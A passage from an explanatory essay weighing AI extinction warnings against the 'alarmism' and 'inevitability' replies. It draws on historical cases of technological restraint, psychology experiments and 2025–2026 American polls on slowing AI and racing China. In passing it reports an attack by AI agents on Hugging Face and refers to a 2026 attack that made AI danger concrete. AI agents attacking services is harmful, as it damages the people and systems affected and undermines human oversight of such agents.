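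The same arithmetic can justify fearing almost anything. If a disaster would kill all eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, enough to make many precautions seem worthwhile. But anyone can invent disasters with those odds. If a thousand people each describe one and ask for a thousandth of the world's income to prevent it, nothing is left for anything else. Max More told Bill Joy that this reasoning is close to Pascal's wager. Astral Codex Ten accepts that it breaks down for very small chances, but adds that nobody has a good theory of where "very small" begins.

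Precautions can also kill. Grace (2022) notes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. A fair calculation has to include the harm a precaution might do, including unlikely but terrible harm.

This objection works well against a warning whose probability nobody can estimate within a factor of a thousand, but not against one like that of Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. A 10% risk falls between the two thresholds for the swine flu vaccine, 7% and 11%, and the harm would be far greater, so the case for taking it seriously doesn't rest on a tiny chance of enormous harm. Hubinger's critics have to argue that his estimate is wrong. They may be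 right, since he had no record of past epidemics to base it on.

### Technologies that people left alone

The race argument depends on a different count. If someone always builds a useful technology, it should be hard to find valuable ones that nobody pursued. AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, went looking for them. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws the lessons:

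- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could offset global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with benefits perhaps a thousand times larger. Opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has stopped even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it. In the United States, safety rules multiplied the cost of building plants by about ten.
- **Challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month sooner. Nobody ran such a trial until after regulators had approved several vaccines.

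According to AI Impacts, a few respected scientists can have great influence while a field is young. Regulators also tend to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. A technology nobody uses stays expensive because engineers don't get the practice that would make it cheaper.

The main weakness of these cases, which AI Impacts admits, is that it is unclear who would have collected the benefits. A country that paid for geoengineering would cool its rivals as well. Cleaner air from nuclear power helps everybody a little but doesn't make any one company rich. So nobody was giving up a lead over a competitor, which is what the race argument is about. The cases also show that restraint can be a mistake. AI Impacts thinks public support for the present nuclear safety rules is badly misguided.

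Grace also argues against the idea that technology is unstoppable by saying that the forces behind it are often weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This shows that progress can be slow when nobody is working on it, but it is less reassuring about a technology that the world's richest companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to develop.

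### Cloning and edited babies

Human reproductive cloning is a clearer example of restraint, because scientists have known roughly how to do it for almost thirty years. In 1997 researchers in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult sheep's cell. Many countries quickly banned the cloning of people, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. The United States has never passed a federal ban. Companies now clone pets and livestock, and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has shown that a cloned human exists.

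Laws are patchy, so they can't fully explain the restraint on human cloning. Danger to the child explains much more. Dolly was the only success among 277 reconstructed eggs, and the Chinese team implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy monkeys. There was also little to gain, since infertile couples had other options and a government that wanted to copy its best scientists would have to wait decades for the clones to grow up. The example therefore refutes the claim that somebody always does whatever is possible, but it is weak evidence of how people behave when the reward is large.

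Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants will inherit. It is more tempting because it might one day prevent diseases or make children healthier or cleverer than their rivals. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. He had worked largely in secret and breached a broad agreement among scientists that nobody should try this yet.

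A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime, even though it had a lead to protect. Countries therefore don't always race. In March 2019, 18 scientists from seven countries called for a global moratorium, including Paul Berg, who had organised the pause on recombinant DNA in 1974. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said that he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature.

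So restraint failed once, and punishment then restored it. It helped that the harm, though grave, reached at most three children and their families, so the rest of the world had time to respond. But restraint may be weakening. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. If the method becomes reliable, the strongest reason for holding back will disappear, and a country that allows it may attract customers from those that don't.

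### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are a harder test of restraint, because the armies involved feared each other. The United States gave up its own in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned them worldwide but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that took formal charge of the treaty, yet within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons.

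The secret programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

The race argument was right that a rival would build the weapon and that American restraint would not stop it. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, which inspections might have disproved. But the case counts against the argument's premise that coming second is worse than the danger. The only people the Soviet programme is known to have killed were Soviet citizens, and the United States lost nothing by going without these weapons throughout that period, because it could deter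 an attack in other ways.

Most governments have kept to the ban on biological weapons, although the US State Department still judges that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes. One reason for the restraint is moral, and another is that germs make poor weapons for most armies, since they act slowly and the wind can blow them back at the attacker. AI Impacts cites the Soviet programme as its best example of a government doing in secret what nearly everyone condemns.

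### Where restraint fails

The table compares these cases with the hydrogen bomb to show what they lacked. It also includes CFCs, another technology that the world gave up.

| Technology | What a cheat could gain | How others could find out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Notoriety | The birth, if announced | No confirmed case |
| Germline editing | Fame, perhaps a market later | The birth, if announced | Three known children, then prison |
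| Biological weapons | A weapon of doubtful use | Defectors and accidents | Most states complied, one cheated massively |
| CFCs | A cheap chemical | Air samples | Almost complete phase-out |
| Hydrogen bomb | Great military power | Test explosions | Both rivals built it |

Restraint held best where cheating brought little advantage or where people had a substitute, as manufacturers did for CFCs. This mattered more than whether cheating could be detected. Everyone could detect a hydrogen bomb test, but countries built the bomb anyway. Detection does help when the advantage is small enough. In 2018 scientists noticed that one banned CFC was not declining as expected. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions fell after the government acted.

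AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread once the designs exist and people can see the benefits. By that standard, AI is a difficult case. Its developers already have the designs and expect enormous profits, and, as AI Impacts points out, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one updating a search engine. A single AI failure might also endanger everybody, whereas a country that built one unsafe reactor did not.

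Grace replies that an AI system that would probably destroy its builders is worth nothing to them, so no one has an economic incentive to build it. Only people who think they can control the system expect a large gain from it. On this view, restraint depends mostly on persuading the builders of the danger, so the race argument depends on the evidence for the warning.

### Why neither count gives a rate

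The way people find cases biases both counts. Pessimists Archive, whose supporters fund it to defend technological progress, looks for fears that now seem silly. AI Impacts looks for technologies that somebody resisted. Because neither began with a list of all warnings or all tempting technologies, their collections can show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

If a warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so every past prediction of that kind is bound to look false. The record therefore can't show whether such disasters are nearly impossible or humanity has been lucky. Restraint may be more common than it seems, because an idea that engineers dropped early may leave no trace. But a programme that is still secret also looks like restraint, as Biopreparat did for more than 15 years.

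A fairer count of warnings would start from a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. Hansen and Tickner's 32 unsettled cases could serve as a small list of this kind, and some have begun to settle. In 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. The evidence against DEHP, a plastic softener, has strengthened, and the European Union now restricts it because it can harm fertility.

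## What experiments and polls show about the effect of these arguments

Both replies can persuade people even when they are wrong. People who hear that a technology can't be stopped may object to it less, and they may stop worrying if they hear that the person warning them is an alarmist. Historical cases can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows what people would have thought in the winter of 1949 without the talk of inevitability. Researchers can test it in an experiment by randomly choosing who hears an argument and then comparing the groups.

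### Coming to like what seems likely

In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) tested whether people like an outcome more when it seems more likely. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each survey began with one of five forecasts from a supposedly expert group, ranging from a 51%–43% win for Al Gore to a 51%–43% win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's victory would be, from 1 to 9.

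Republicans thought less of a Bush presidency when he was forecast to lose, and more of a Gore presidency when Gore was forecast to win. Democrats also thought less of a Gore presidency when he was forecast to lose. They thought slightly more of a Bush presidency when he was forecast to win, but that result was too weak to rule out chance by the usual standard. The forecasts made no difference to people who supported neither party.

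In a second study, 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees at 20%, 50% or 80%. Some read about a rise and others about a cut, and the change was either very large or small. Students minded a very large rise less when it seemed likely, and wanted a very large cut less when it seemed unlikely. The odds had no effect on how they felt about small changes. Students still much preferred cuts to rises, whatever the odds. The stated odds also had a fairly weak effect on what students believed. When a separate group of 183 students read the same statements, raising the stated chance from 20% to 80% raised their belief that the change would happen only from 4.3 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale.

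The proposed explanation is that people bring their wishes into line with their expectations so that bad news will hurt less, and because they want to believe that their society is basically all right. They do this only when they care about the outcome, because otherwise bad news would not hurt. Kay and colleagues admit that their methods reveal little about the mental steps involved, and that people sometimes rebel against what they are told to expect.

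Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, studied what happens when an expected change becomes real. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the sample sizes for her three field studies:

- **A ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco.** She surveyed 29 residents just before it took effect and 50 the following week. The later group viewed the ban more favourably.
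- **A ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in Ontario.** All 248 participants were smokers who had already reported where they smoked. The 121 who answered again after the ban remembered smoking less in the banned places than they had first reported. The 127 who answered again just before it did not change their accounts.
- **Donald Trump's first inauguration.** She surveyed 621 Americans in December 2016, shortly before the ceremony and in the three days after it. After he took office, nearly twice as many people became more positive about him as became more negative.

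The San Francisco sample is tiny, and the Ontario study measured memory instead of approval. The Trump study is the best of the three because Laurin published her plan in advance and followed the same people throughout. New presidents often get a friendly reception, but she found the shift even among people who disliked his performance at the inauguration and those who had learned nothing new about him.

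She attributes the effect to what she calls "psychological realness". According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, people rationalise a situation when they feel it is certain, stable and impossible to escape. The effect varies by issue. Support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court established them in 1973, but the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage changed opinion less.

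Neither Laurin nor Kay and colleagues studied a technology race. If the same psychology applies to AI, telling worried people that nobody can stop it should make them dislike it slightly less. That is well short of persuading them to support a race, because someone who accepts powerful AI may not care which country builds it first. It is also unclear whether people can talk themselves into accepting a danger to their lives the way they can an unwelcome president, whom they can vote out four years later.

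The effect could also help those who want to restrain AI. Two of Laurin's three cases were bans, and people minded both less once they were in force. She concludes in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (Association for Psychological Science) that polls taken before a new policy starts will overestimate opposition to it. A legal limit on AI development might therefore become more popular after it passed, if people believed it would last.

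### Reading about extinction

Critics of the 2023 warnings said that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, about 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various dangers and benefits of AI.

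Reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.28 in the first experiment, 0.25 in the third). It did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms, and in the first experiment they thought AI slightly more capable of causing those harms too. Participants still thought present harms much more likely than a catastrophe, even right after reading about one.

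The second experiment gives the critics some support. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the project's many hypotheses. The third experiment, which was larger and used the same question, found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. The drop in the second experiment was therefore probably a fluke, though a small distracting effect remains possible.

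The experiments also suggest that a few alarming headlines don't cause the panic that people who speak of technopanics fear. But years of such headlines might have more effect than five read in one sitting. The participants were paid volunteers from an online service, and they took part in 2024, two years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

A more serious gap is that Hoes and Gilardi studied readers, while many critics worried about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, points out that their result does not show what happens to research funding and regulators' attention.

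Warnings can also change beliefs without moving anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond more to dangers they can connect with their own lives. These explanations are plausible but come from older research on other subjects, and a ranking of messages can't show which of them is right.

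Trippenbach and three colleagues work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, and they wanted to know which arguments would be effective. They believe the danger of extinction is real, so it was not in their interest to find that talking about it works badly. But they ran the test before the events of 2026 gave people a concrete attack to think about.

### Experiments on the two replies

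Few experiments have tested the replies themselves. The closest is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey of 2,000 Americans that researchers then at Oxford ran in 2018. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people read nothing more. The others also read one of three short news articles:

| Article | Person quoted | Effect on opinion |
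|---|---|---|
| America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior national security official | Little |
| An arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Cut agreement that America should invest more in military AI by 27% |
| An arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking | Little |

The race argument therefore hardly changed anyone's mind, whereas one of the two warnings about the race did. But the test was biased against the race argument. Even the people who read no article had just heard that an arms race was under way, so the national security official's argument may have added little.

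The difference between Musk and Hawking is also hard to interpret, because the two quotations made different points. To test whether the warner's identity matters, an experiment would have to attribute the same words to different people, such as a company head and a scientist with nothing to sell.

On average, Americans in this survey weakly agreed both that the country should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages. Answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Many people evidently saw no conflict between racing and cooperating, though those who read Musk's warning were more likely to see one.

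None of these studies tested the charge of alarmism, so we don't know whether calling a warner hysterical lowers people's estimate of the danger or only their opinion of the warner. We also don't know whether the two replies are more effective together, as the two-player game suggests they should be. A researcher could find out by giving people the same warning, followed by one reply, both or neither, and asking whether they would support a slowdown.

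### What Americans want

Polls have given very different impressions of how much Americans care about beating China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 adults to rate how important American leadership was, and concluded that the public agreed with the White House that the country must win the race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the country to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". Neither question mentioned anything people might have to give up for the lead.

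Other pollsters asked about safety, speed and rules. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults in September 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults later that month. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

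| What the pollster asked | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How important is American leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 6 or more: 72% (10: 37%) | RAND, spring 2025 |
| How important is it for America to be the world's leader in developing AI? | Extremely or very: 43%. Somewhat: 34%. Not too or not at all: 22% | Pew Research Center, June 2026 |
| Which matters more, developing AI safely and responsibly or staying ahead of the rest of the world? | Safely: 73%. Ahead: 23% | Reuters/Ipsos in The Straits Times, September 2026 |
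| Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good: 55%. Bad: 13% | Reuters/Ipsos in The Straits Times, September 2026 |
| Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast: 64%. About right: 27%. Too slowly: 8% | AP-NORC in Labow, September 2026 |
| Has the government done too little or too much to regulate AI? | Too little: 68%. About right: 22%. Too much: 8% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June and July 2026 |

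Part of the gap between RAND's and Pew's headline numbers comes from how each counted support. RAND counted every score above the midpoint as support. If Pew had also counted people who thought leadership somewhat important, its figure would have been 77%.

The question that pitted safety against staying ahead made safety easy to choose. Hardly anyone wants unsafe and irresponsible AI, and respondents weren't told that safety would mean America losing its lead. The 2025 Axios Harris poll reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) has the same problem. In it, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, but the alternative was to rush and risk mistakes.

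The polling firm Change Research posed a harsher trade-off. In April, it asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and America's lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose the rules, even if that meant potentially giving up the lead. Republicans were less keen, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. Because the loss was described only as potential, some voters may have thought America would keep its lead.

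However, the public does want the United States to stay ahead of China. In an earlier Change Research poll, from March 2025, a majority supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults. Most wanted AI development to slow down and very few wanted it to stop, but most also thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China.

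Those wishes are compatible if both countries slow down, or if America is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. Comparisons of models put American ones some months ahead, but in Pew's survey only 12% of Americans thought the United States was more advanced in AI, while 36% thought China was. So most people who want a slowdown can't be relying on Amodei's idea of giving up part of a lead. Some may expect China to slow down too, and others may want both things without having worked out how to get them. A pollster could separate these groups by asking whether they would still want to slow down if China refused.

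Some poll questions about China are too vague to interpret. In February and March 2026, Annenberg asked what impact AI would have on "U.S. competition with China", and 43% expected a negative one while 5% expected a positive one. A person who answered "negative" might have feared that America would fall behind or that the rivalry would become more dangerous, and these two fears support opposite policies.

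### The public and the people in charge

The charge of alarmism comes mainly from politicians, investors and executives. Two weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Only 31% of adults approved of how he was dealing with AI. In Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 67% of the 4,446 people surveyed expected AI to have consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. Such fears were common well before Amodei's essay. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

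People can think AI is moving too fast without accepting the warnings of extinction. They may be worried about jobs, electricity bills or what AI does to their children. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys of 2026, and a data centre can cause problems for people nearby even if AI is perfectly safe. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press for its story on the AP-NORC poll, was most worried about self-driving trucks.

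The race argument is more evenly shared. Many voters want America to lead, as Trump and Biden both did, but they mostly reject the conclusion that the country must therefore avoid strict rules. Senator Ted Cruz drew that conclusion in 2025, when he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style regulations, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

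Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, noticed the same gap between voters and people in power. The poll she reported came from a coalition of artists' groups that wants AI companies to respect copyright, so it is weaker evidence than the others, but independent pollsters got similar answers.

The preference for rules extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, as were people who knew more about it.

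Ordinary people can be fatalists too, usually without wanting to race. Theusch said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", and added that it was going to evolve. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, rejected even this fatalism, telling the same reporters that she didn't understand why Americans couldn't be more humane about AI than to say, "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it."

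Polls show no sign that years of hearing that nobody can stop AI have made Americans like it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March. That was only three points more than in August, which could be chance. The polls also don't disprove the psychological research, since people might have disliked AI even more without the talk of inevitability.

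Politicians have been able to ignore these opinions partly because few voters cared enough about them. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people in June 2025 ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. When the public pays little attention to an issue, lobbyists and officials have more influence over it. By September 2026, 69% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos they had followed news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. But neither party had much to gain from this attention yet. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither.
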